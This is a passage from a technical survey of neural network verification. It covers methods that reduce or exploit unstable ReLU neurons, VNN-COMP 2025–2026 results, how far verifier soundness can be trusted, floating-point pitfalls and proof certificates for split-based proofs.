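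The measured savings are within this limit. On 500 problems from the same five kinds of networks, BMiner-G took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network. Its largest saving on a single problem was 44.7%, and in the worst case it took 16.7% longer. BMiner-E saved only about 4% on average. The difference between the two came from long paths, because there is little to skip on short ones. In one problem, on paths with 16 to 40 splits, BMiner-G needed an average of 6.3 bounds to find the closing point and BMiner-E needed 11.2.

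Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva on the same problems, and reported proofs and counterexamples separately:

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Total solved of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
| BMiner-E | 366 | 8 | 374 |
| BMiner-G | 373 | 12 | 385 |

Oliva solved far more problems than α,β-CROWN in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but here it solved fewer. It still found six times as many counterexamples, but most of the properties that any verifier settled in this set were true, and α,β-CROWN proved 80 more of those than Oliva did. Which verifier solves more problems therefore depends heavily on how many of the properties are false. α,β-CROWN also refuted only seven properties, which seems low for a verifier that usually begins with an attack, and Ren and colleagues don't say whether the attack was switched on.

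The better version of BMiner solved only 14 more problems than α,β-CROWN, so BMiner mainly saves a moderate amount of time on proofs. These experiments ran on an 8-core processor, like the tests of ABONN and Oliva. Ren and colleagues leave building a GPU version, combining BMiner with falsification and choosing which paths to search first to future work.

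## Training, detection and merging: leaving fewer unstable neurons to split

The verifiers described so far mostly take the unstable neurons as given and try to search the tree of splits efficiently. If ten of those neurons could be removed before the search, the largest possible tree would shrink by a factor of about 1,000, whatever the branching heuristic. Researchers have tried to do this by training networks with fewer unstable neurons, by showing that more neurons in an existing network are stable, and by verifying a smaller network in place of the original. The proofs don't all cover the same network. After retraining, for example, a proof applies only to the new network.

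### Training for stability

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained image classifiers so that they would be easier to verify afterwards. Training adjusts a network's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each ReLU, with pre-activation bounds l and u, they added the following term to the loss, multiplied by a chosen weight:

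−tanh(1 + l·u).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For a stable neuron, l·u is zero or positive, so the term lies between −1 and about −0.76. For an unstable neuron, l·u is negative and the term can approach 1. Neurons A and B in the two-neuron network range from −2 to 2, so each would have a term of 0.995. Training lowers the term by moving both bounds to the same side of zero.

Multiplying the signs of l and u would measure stability more directly, but that product jumps between −1 and 1, so it provides no gradient for training. The smooth version is steepest where l·u = −1 and only about 1% as steep where l·u = −4, so it does little to stabilize neurons that are far from stable.

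The bounds have to be quick to compute because they change at every training step. Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, improved for neurons that are always active. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons have pre-activations x + 2 and 2 − x. Both are always active, so their outputs always sum to 4, but ordinary interval arithmetic only shows that the sum lies between 3 and 5. The improved version keeps the formulas of such neurons, so x cancels. The bounds are still loose, so training also penalises some stable neurons, but it never misses an unstable one.

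Xiao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the new term, using a MILP solver limited to 120 seconds per image to verify them. Each cell in the table gives the value without the term, then the value with it. The pixel change is the maximum allowed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and pixel change | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time (seconds) | Proved robust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
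| Digits, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.4 → 0.5 | 91.6% → 94.3% | 98.9% → 98.7% |
| Digits, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 | 86.5% → 89.8% | 98.4% → 98.1% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 | 78.0% → 80.7% | 97.8% → 97.3% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 | 45.5% → 45.9% | 64.6% → 61.1% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 | 7.1% → 20.3% | 50.7% → 40.5% |

On the digits, solving became 4 to 13 times faster and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A larger weight on the term made solving 65 times faster at a pixel change of 0.1, but lowered accuracy by a full percentage point. These speedups exclude the 4 to 10 seconds per digit that the verifier takes to compute bounds and set up each problem. With that time included, the digit networks in the table were 2.4 to 3 times faster to verify.

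On CIFAR10, the speedup was only 1.6 to 3.7 times and the loss of accuracy was much larger. At a pixel change of 8/255, the verifier proved nearly three times as many images robust when the network was trained with the term, but the network misclassified ten more of every 100 unaltered images. It may also have become less robust, because the verifier showed that it is robust on at most 22.7% of the images, while the best upper limit for the network trained without the term, found by an attack, was 31.3%.

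Both networks in each comparison already had several other changes that help verification. With none of these changes, the solver proved only 19 of 100 digit images robust when given an hour for each. The most effective change was a penalty on large weights, which pushes many weights close to zero. It reduced the average solving time from 2,970 seconds to 22 and the number of unstable ReLUs from 1,518 to 505. Xiao and colleagues also deleted ReLUs that were active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and substituted the identity function for those that were inactive on fewer than 10%.

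### Linearity grafting: replacing chosen neurons

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, took this kind of replacement further. They start with a network trained to resist attacks and give each neuron two scores between 0 and 1. The instability score ranks neurons by the number of images on which they are unstable. The significance score ranks them by importance to the network's output, for instance by the size of the gradient. Chen and colleagues then replace the neurons with the highest value of

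γ × instability − significance.

To replace 20% of the neurons, they choose four groups of 5%, lowering γ from 2 to 1.5, 1 and finally 0, so the last group contains the least significant neurons that remain. They replace each chosen ReLU with a straight line ax + b, then train further to adjust a and b and recover accuracy. Ordinary pruning is the special case where a and b are fixed at zero.

A grafted neuron never needs a split, but the network now computes a different function. For example, the two-neuron network with the constant 1.9 has a counterexample at (1, 1), where f is −0.1. If we replace B's ReLU with the line 0.5x − 0.25, bound propagation gives

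f ≥ 1.025 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2,

which is at least 0.025. The property is now true, and the verifier can prove it without a split, but the original network still violates it at (1, 1).

Chen and colleagues used grafting to verify networks with more than 17 million parameters. For one of these networks, they report a verified accuracy of 32.3% on CIFAR10 at a pixel change of 8/255. Before grafting, some of their networks had so many unstable neurons that α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card. They present grafting as a less computationally demanding alternative to certified training, which trains a network on a verifier's own bounds. In earlier work, certified training on CIFAR10 took 2,000 to 3,200 passes through the data, compared with 100 to 200 for ordinary training against attacks.

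A later paper, *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), explains part of the effect through the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change within the region. It proves that replacing unstable ReLUs with lines of slope 1 or less tightens this constant. Replacing the neurons that cause the most relaxation error tightens it more than replacing random ones.

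Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, object that neither stability training nor grafting verifies the original network. This rules out both methods for an auditor checking a network already in use, but it doesn't matter to developers who will use the new network anyway.

### VeriStable: finding neurons that have become stable

If the network can't be changed, the verifier can only look for neurons that are already stable. Zhong and colleagues show that identifying them exactly is NP-hard by adding a ReLU after the network's output f. If f is positive somewhere in the input region, the new ReLU is stable exactly when f is never negative in that region. A fast exact test for stability would therefore also verify the network quickly. In practice, a verifier has to decide how much time to spend looking for stable neurons.

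Duong and colleagues spend some of that time during the search, because fixing some neurons can make others stable. Their verifier VeriStable extends NeuralSAT, the solver that served as a baseline for Oliva. At selected sub-problems, it does the following:

1. List the neurons that are still unstable, starting with those that have a bound closest to zero.
2. Take the first 64 and use an optimisation solver to tighten whichever bound is nearer to zero, taking into account the phases fixed so far.
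3. If that bound reaches zero, treat the neuron as stable. Otherwise try the other bound.

This is nearly the opposite of Marabou's polarity rule, which picks balanced neurons first. An unbalanced neuron may need only a small improvement in one bound to become stable. In the network with neurons C, D and E, VeriStable would try D and E first, because their lower bound of −1 is closer to zero than either of C's bounds. Treating C exactly would then make both stable, as in partial MILP.

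VeriStable also handles up to 4,000 sub-problems in parallel and restarts the search when the tree grows too large. After a restart, it splits neurons in a different order but keeps the combinations of phases it has already ruled out.

Duong and colleagues tested these features on problems chosen to be hard. They generated 38 digit-classification networks and 16 robustness properties, then discarded every combination that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB solved within 200 seconds. Of the 90 problems left, they used the 51 that at least one verifier could solve. The property holds in all 51. The time limit was 900 seconds.

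| Version | Solved of 51 | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilisation only | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search only | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Stabilisation helped little on its own, but adding it to parallel search raised the number of problems solved from 14 to 38. Duong and colleagues explain that it makes the tree narrower, so the parallel search covers more of the tree at each step. VeriStable stabilised most neurons early in the search, when each stabilised neuron removes the largest part of the tree. The solver used a substantial share of the running time, so the benefit of stabilisation depends on where the verifier uses it.

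On the same 51 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 40 and MN-BaB solved 20. This comparison favours VeriStable, because the selection had removed every problem that either of the other two could solve quickly. On the five standard benchmarks in the study, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties, 25 more than NeuralSAT, so the new features also helped on problems not selected for difficulty.

α,β-CROWN now tightens bounds inside sub-problems too. In 2025, its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which does this and also discards parts of the region that cannot contain a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) repeats the developers' claim that Clip-and-Verify can cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one kind of control problem. NeuralSAT came second in that competition.

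### REDNet: removing stable neurons

A verifier has to pass bounds through stable neurons in every sub-problem, even though it does not split them. Zhong and colleagues remove most of them before the search, which produces a smaller network called a REDNet. They find the stable neurons with CROWN's bound propagation, delete the inactive ones and merge the active ones.

In an example from the paper, three always-active neurons feed two outputs. Together, they contribute x1 − x2 + 1 to the first output and 3·x1 + x2 + 7 to the second, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. Two new neurons can compute these sums directly. The first sum can fall to −1, where a ReLU would change it, so REDNet adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. REDNet can reduce any number of always-active neurons in a layer to as many neurons as the next layer has. It works backwards from the output, so when it reaches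 a layer, the next layer is already small.

Within the input region, the reduced network computes the same function as the original, apart from rounding errors, so a proof or counterexample for one holds for the other. Outside the region, the stable neurons may change phase and the two networks may differ, so each new region needs its own reduction.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 359 robustness properties of 12 networks, leaving out properties known to be false. The reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average, and the reduction took between 0.1 and 3.5 seconds. The largest network shrank from 286,820 ReLUs to about 7,200. A fully connected digit network shrank much less, from 1,536 to 992. Using α-CROWN's tighter bounds removed only a few more neurons and usually took at least about ten times as long.

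The gain in speed was much smaller than the reduction in size. With a limit of 300 seconds, α,β-CROWN was 1.5 times faster on average and proved 346 properties instead of 335. This is expected because REDNet makes each sub-problem quicker to process but removes no unstable neurons. Merging can still change the tree by altering the weights that branching heuristics use, but it does not generally make the tree smaller. α,β-CROWN was 2.5 times faster on the largest network, but only 1.1 times faster on the fully connected digit network.

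Zhong and colleagues also report that VeriNet proved 102 properties with the reduction, instead of 81. Of the 21 extra properties, 18 were on two networks that VeriNet could not read in their original form. REDNet made these networks readable by turning layers of many kinds into a sequence of fully connected layers. On the networks it could already read, VeriNet proved only three more properties, although it was 1.65 times faster on average. The incomplete verifier PRIMA benefited more, proving 98 properties instead of 61, because its bounding time grows steeply with the size of each layer.

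### ARVerifier: merging similar neurons

REDNet merges only stable neurons, so the network still computes the same function. ARVerifier, the tool in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, also merges unstable ones, which changes the function. For a property that requires the output to stay below some limit, the merged network's output is never lower than the original's, so if the merged network stays below the limit, the original does too.

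Suppose x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1 and the output is

ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1).

Both neurons are unstable, and the output is largest at (1, 1), where it is 4. To merge them, we take the larger of the two weights for each input and add the outgoing weights, which gives 2·ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1). This network has only one unstable neuron, and its largest output is 6. If the limit is 7, a proof on the merged network also covers the original. If the limit is 5, the merged network has a counterexample at (1, 1). The counterexample is spurious because the original network outputs only 4 there, so ARVerifier has to undo part of the merging and try again.

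Merging works this way only if raising a neuron's value always moves the output in the same direction. In most networks, a neuron raises the output through some connections and lowers it through others. ARVerifier therefore first splits each neuron into two copies, one for each direction, which doubles the size of the network. It then merges copies of the same type whose bounds overlap most and whose weights and sample values are most alike. It favors merging in later layers because fewer layers remain to amplify the errors.

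ARVerifier runs projected gradient descent on the original network and saves the visited inputs that satisfy the property. It stops merging neurons as soon as the merged network violates the property at one of these inputs. They lie closer to a possible violation than random inputs do, so they reveal excessive merging sooner. After a spurious counterexample, ARVerifier restores the neuron whose return should lower the output most at that input, preferring neurons in early layers.

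The experiments used 186 ACAS Xu problems and 150 robustness problems on digit networks with 2, 4 and 6 hidden layers. The table gives totals with a 30-minute limit per problem. Each cell shows the figure for the verifier alone, then for the same verifier with ARVerifier.

| Verifier | Solved of 336 | Total time (hours) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 316 → 323 | 10.9 → 9.7 | 11.61% |
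| VeriNet | 302 → 315 | 17.6 → 14.3 | 18.70% |
| Marabou | 272 → 288 | 42.7 → 37.5 | 12.20% |

Nearly all the savings for α,β-CROWN and VeriNet came from the deeper digit networks. On the network with two hidden layers, α,β-CROWN alone needed less than half a second per problem, and merging raised this to two to three seconds. On ACAS Xu, ARVerifier slowed both verifiers but cut Marabou's time by about 15%.

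The paper attributes the savings to a smaller network, but its figures show at most a small reduction. The four-layer network originally had 1,024 hidden neurons. With VeriNet, its merged versions averaged 998 and 987 neurons at the two pixel changes tested. The two-layer network started with 512, and its merged versions averaged 560 and 490. Merging mostly undoes the doubling from the first step. The paper does not report the number of unstable neurons, which would show whether the search really had fewer neurons to split.

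The paper also compares ARVerifier with two earlier merging methods, reporting improvements of 26.64% over NARv and 46.87% over CEGAR-NN. These percentages use different baselines. Measured as time saved, like the figures in the table, they are 21.0% and 46.9%. CEGAR-NN did worst because its first step makes the network four times as large.

### Relusplitter: the same function with more unstable neurons

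If unstable neurons make verification hard, adding more of them without changing the function a network computes should make it harder. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built Relusplitter to do this because many existing benchmarks had become too easy, or were too hard, to distinguish between verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes how the tool takes a network and a property and makes some of the stable neurons unstable while keeping the network equivalent. The competition's version starts from problems in four earlier benchmarks: ACAS Xu, MNIST_FC, Oval21 and Cifar Biasfield.

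One way to do this uses the fact that x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for every x. Suppose x1 lies between −1 and 1 and

f = ReLU(x1 + 3) − x1 − 2.75.

The neuron is always active, so f is always 0.25 and a verifier immediately proves that f is positive. Replacing ReLU(x1 + 3) with ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) + 3 leaves the function unchanged but gives the network two unstable neurons. The triangle relaxation then gives a lower bound of −0.25 at x1 = 0, so the verifier has to split. Fixing either neuron also fixes the other, so the verifier finishes in three problems instead of one.

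REDNet could not undo this change, because both new neurons really change phase within the region. Tighter bounds also would not make them stable until the verifier has split one of them.

The competition report gives no measurement of how much harder Relusplitter makes the problems. It says that Li and Nguyen allowed three times the usual time limit for the generated problems, but the actual slowdown could be smaller or much larger. The construction still shows that the number of unstable neurons depends partly on how the network is written. In the example, the number rises from zero to two while every output stays the same. One split settles both neurons, so the count also overstates the added work.

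The number of unstable ReLUs predicts solving time even less well when the networks compute different functions. In Xiao and colleagues' digit networks trained without the stability term, the average number of unstable ReLUs fell from 278 to 161 as the pixel change grew from 0.1 to 0.3, but the solving time almost doubled. Among the networks trained with the term, the CIFAR10 network for a pixel change of 8/255 had 54 unstable ReLUs and took 22 seconds per image, while the digit network for a change of 0.1 had almost twice as many and took half a second. Deleting very small weights from a digit network nearly halved its solving time but left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged. Xiao and colleagues found that solving time was strongly correlated with both the number of unstable ReLUs and the total number of variables. However, some problems with few unstable ReLUs still took a long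 time, and they left the reason as an open question.

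## VNN-COMP: how the verifiers compare and how far their answers can be trusted

Most published comparisons of verifiers are by developers of one of the verifiers being compared, who also choose the problems and the machine. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers under common rules every year since 2020. α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, slightly ahead of Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool.

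*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* sets out the rules. The organisers run every verifier themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team supplies its settings and picks one of three machines of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with more processor cores instead. All networks use the ONNX file format, and all properties use VNN-LIB. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit, such as 20 seconds or six minutes. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits should add up to at most six hours, though two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026.

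A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100 points and none gets less than zero, and add up the results. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as SafeNLP, which has 1,080. Since 2025 there has been no bonus for answering faster within the time limit.

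### Results in 2026 and 2025

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances on 467 networks:

| Verifier | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
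| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. On an additional track of six benchmarks, α,β-CROWN got all 600 possible points, Vibecheck 574 and PyRAT 478.

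The networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but size doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, the image classifier VGG16, though some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters each but use more complicated operations than ReLU.

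In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN finished first on the 16 regular benchmarks, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The competition also had nine extended benchmarks, and the largest network was again VGG16.

NeuralSAT fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, partly because it gave wrong answers. It got 86 instances wrong on SafeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench, which reduced its score on both benchmarks to zero. If it had left those 94 instances unanswered, it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished third.

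### What the leading verifiers split

α,β-CROWN can split neurons or inputs, and hands some small networks to a MILP solver. Its published heuristics include BaBSR and FSB, but the competition report doesn't say which one it used on each benchmark. Vibecheck combines several kinds of bounds with its own branch and bound on the GPU, again with no heuristic named.

PyRAT uses a heuristic called ReCIPH to split inputs on small networks, and it splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. NeuralSAT fixes neuron phases in the manner of a satisfiability solver and uses the same settings on every benchmark. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

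Several verifiers look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. NNV tests a fixed number of samples first, and α,β-CROWN normally begins with an attack. Agate instead runs its attack and its input splitting in parallel.

SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much the attack contributes. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built it as a baseline that runs projected gradient descent, then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits the problem. It refuted 85% as many properties as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many. On SafeNLP, it found all 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but proved 161 properties, compared with 418 for α,β-CROWN.

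This suggests that attacks find most of the counterexamples in the competition and that splitting matters mainly for proofs. But SuperSimple ran without a GPU and scored points on only 15 of the 24 benchmarks, so splitting doesn't explain the whole difference. It solved 149 of the 150 malware instances, so that benchmark is of little use for comparing branching heuristics.

### Why the ranking cannot isolate a heuristic

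No two verifiers in the competition differ only in how they choose which neuron to split. For example, α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds, while PyRAT uses zonotopes, geometric shapes that enclose a layer's possible outputs. If one verifier solves more problems than another, the reason may be tighter bounds, better use of the GPU, a stronger attack or support for an unusual operation. On LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on controller stability, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, while PyRAT solved eight and most other verifiers solved none. Different branching heuristics are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

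The verifiers also differ in how they were tuned. NNV's developers chose a method for each benchmark, and the organisers aim to reduce tuning in future editions. Bugs can matter even more. Agate came last after a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

The choice of benchmarks could also favour some teams. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, more than any other team. This doesn't seem to be why α,β-CROWN won, since it had the top score on all 17 of the others and Vibecheck scored slightly higher than it on the seven. But PyRAT did much worse on those seven, averaging 54 points compared with 84 on the rest.

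VNN-COMP scores do not reflect many of the effects of a splitting heuristic. Nine verifiers solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing controller, and each got 100 points. They would have scored the same even if one had needed a thousand times as many sub-problems as another. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved every problem even in Relusplitter, whose problems are deliberately made harder.

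A comparison that isolates the heuristic has to use one verifier and change only the rule that chooses the neuron, keeping the bounding method, machine, batch size and time limit the same. The test should exclude problems that an attack run beforehand can solve and properties that the verifier can prove without splitting. The experimenter should tune each rule on problems outside the test and report proofs and refutations separately, with both the number of sub-problems and the time. The DeepSplit and β-CROWN experiments that changed only the score came close to this. Bright would be convenient for more such tests, because its developers designed it to accept researchers' own branching heuristics.

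The selection of problems also needs care. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% timed out. He then sampled 60 properties across four levels of difficulty, including 18 of the timeouts. This keeps easy problems from dominating the benchmark, but it measures difficulty by α,β-CROWN's running time. A property that α,β-CROWN's standard heuristic happens to handle badly is more likely to be classed as hard, which gives any alternative heuristic an advantage.

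### Wrong answers, and proofs that nobody can contradict

When one verifier reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must supply a counterexample. The organisers run the network on it, and if the counterexample is valid, every verifier that reported a proof loses 150 points. If no verifier finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points.

A clean record in VNN-COMP is weak evidence that a verifier's method is sound. SobolBox, for example, samples the input region, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these proofs "high-confidence but unsound" because the true extremes may lie beyond the ones it found. SobolBox still earned points for 204 proofs and had the top score on two benchmarks. Its only penalties were for two wrong answers on a benchmark of image generators.

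ACT's result on the vision transformers raises the same problem. ACT earned points for proving all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it proved far fewer on the CIFAR100 classifiers (35 compared with 127). All 200 proofs may be correct. The benchmark's creators had already removed properties that a strong attack could refute, and no verifier refuted any that remained. But with no known counterexamples, a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed, and the creators warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

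Two benchmarks test for such mistakes directly. SAT ReLU turns logical formulas with known answers into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. Half of its 100 properties are true and half are false. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all of them, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one.

SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden from ordinary attacks. In 2025, all its properties were false, so any verifier that claimed a proof probably had a bug. The 2026 version had 60 properties, and several verifiers proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. SuperSimple's gradient attack found none. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the competition was on this benchmark.

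The report's count of wrong answers combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Anyone can detect a bad counterexample by running the network, but a false proof may lead someone to trust an unsafe network.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even checking a counterexample is not entirely simple, because verification treats the network as a function on real numbers, while a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first, and 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first.

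Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples to miss the constraints by a small tolerance. This changes the problem, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. For example, suppose the two-neuron network has the constant 2.00001 instead of 2.25. The minimum of f is then 0.00001, so the property holds. If each input may exceed its range by 0.00001, f falls to −0.00001 at the new corner, and the property fails.

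Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any verifier that claimed a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted it still gets full points, but no other verifier loses any. Contradictory answers can therefore still earn points. In the example, a proof would earn 10 points, and so would submitting (1, 1) as a counterexample, where f is 0.00001.

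Rounding affects proofs in two ways. It can make the verifier's lower bound slightly too high, so that it comes out positive when it should be negative. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for this error when it runs on a CPU. Rounding can also make the network itself behave differently from the real-number function, so even a correct proof about that function may not hold for the program in use.

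A margin can close this second gap. If a verifier proves that f is at least m, and rounding can change the output by at most e, the property holds for the program whenever m is greater than e. On the original two-neuron network, m is 0.25 and e is less than a millionth. But verifiers usually stop as soon as their bound is positive, so they may leave a much smaller margin. Rounding error is also harder to bound for a large network, and e has to hold for the particular program and processor.

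*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that, for this reason, existing neural network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software, and it proposes checking the code directly. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 verification problems in plain C, which general software verifiers can read. The paper tests eight of these verifiers on the benchmark. The largest networks have 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG16's 138 million.

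### What a certificate for a split proof must contain

A verifier could make its proofs as easy to check as counterexamples by recording a certificate. A separate program, much simpler than the verifier, would then check each step. For a proof by splitting, the certificate needs the following parts:

1. The exact network and property, so that the proof cannot refer to a different one.
2. The tree of splits. At every split, the checker confirms that both phases of the neuron are present, so no part of the region is missing.
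3. For each closed sub-problem, a list of multipliers that combine its constraints into a positive lower bound on f, or into a contradiction if no input satisfies them.
4. The same kind of derivation for every pre-activation bound, because a triangle relaxation with a wrong l or u may exclude real behaviour.
5. A justification for any cuts or lemmas, which must not depend on the conclusions they help to prove.

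For the two-neuron network, the proof that splits B first closes two sub-problems. In the active half, the certificate uses A's upper line once to get f ≥ 1.25 − x1, then the constraint x1 ≤ 1 once to get f ≥ 0.25. In the inactive half, A's upper line gives f ≥ 1.25 − (x1 + x2)/2, and using half of each input's upper limit again gives f ≥ 0.25. The certificate must also show that A's pre-activation lies between −2 and 2, which follows from adding the limits on x1 and x2.

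The checker only adds, multiplies and compares, and it can do this with exact fractions. It needs no information about how the verifier found the multipliers or whether rounding affected them. Suppose the verifier recorded 0.999 instead of 1 for A's upper line in the active half. The checker can make up the missing 0.001 using the upper bound of 2 on A's output. The bound being checked then falls from 0.25 to 0.249, which still proves the property. A badly rounded multiplier may make the check fail, but it cannot make a false property pass.

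Such a certificate removes the need to trust the verifier's code. This would be useful for Vibecheck, whose developers wrote it mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, and also for carefully hand-written verifiers, which can still have bugs. The certificate still describes the network as a function on real numbers, so a claim about the running program must also account for rounding.

The size of a certificate is a practical problem. β-CROWN with the FSB branching heuristic averaged about 208,000 branches per property on the Base network, which has 3,172 ReLUs. If half of those branches were closed sub-problems and each needed one multiplier per ReLU, the certificate would contain more than 300 million numbers. A heuristic that needed fewer branches would shorten it.

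A certificate can also be shortened after the search. If the derivation for a closed sub-problem never uses the phase of the last neuron split, it also proves the parent sub-problem, and the checker no longer needs the proof for the other half. Derivations of bounds that no later step uses can also be removed. The 2026 report cites work on proof generation by several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, and lists mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. For now, verifiers in the competition have to submit evidence only for their counterexamples.
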